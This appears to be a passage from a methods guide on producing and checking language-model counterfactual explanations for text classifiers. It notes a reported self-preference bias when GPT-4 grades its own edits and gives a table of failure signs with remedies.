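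A language model can help sort a large sample, but it should not grade its own edits. Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* that GPT-4 favored the counterfactuals it had written. Their analysis suggests that safety training caused this bias, because GPT-4's own texts contained no harmful content. The bias would matter a great deal when the model being explained detects hate speech.

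A final check is to run a second editor of a different type on some of the same inputs, such as a dictionary-based search alongside a language model. If both change the same words, the explanation is less likely to be an artifact of one editor. It also helps to have the second editor fill the gaps that the first one chose. Suppose the label flips when "dull" becomes "superb". If "long" and "loud" in the same place also flip it, removing "dull" was enough to change the label without "superb".

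The table lists signs that something has gone wrong.

| Sign | Likely failure | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The label flips in the old conversation but not in a new one | The earlier exchange influenced the answer | Reject the counterfactual |
| People would give the edited text the new label, but the explained model keeps the old one | The editor follows its own idea of the task | Test more candidates on the explained model |
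| The label flips, but people would keep the old one | An adversarial example or a learned shortcut | Look for the same change in other inputs |
| The label stays flipped after someone undoes part of the edit | Some of the changes were unnecessary | Keep the smallest set that works |
| One method has much smaller edits and a much lower flip rate | It may solve only the easy inputs | Compare the share solved at each number of edits |
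| Perplexity is far below the original's | The editor has rewritten, repeated or shortened the text | Check the edit distance and read the text |
| General readers accept the text and specialists reject it | Misused vocabulary | Restrict the replacements or change the editor |
| Two editors flip the label through unrelated words | Each explanation is only part of the picture | Show both |
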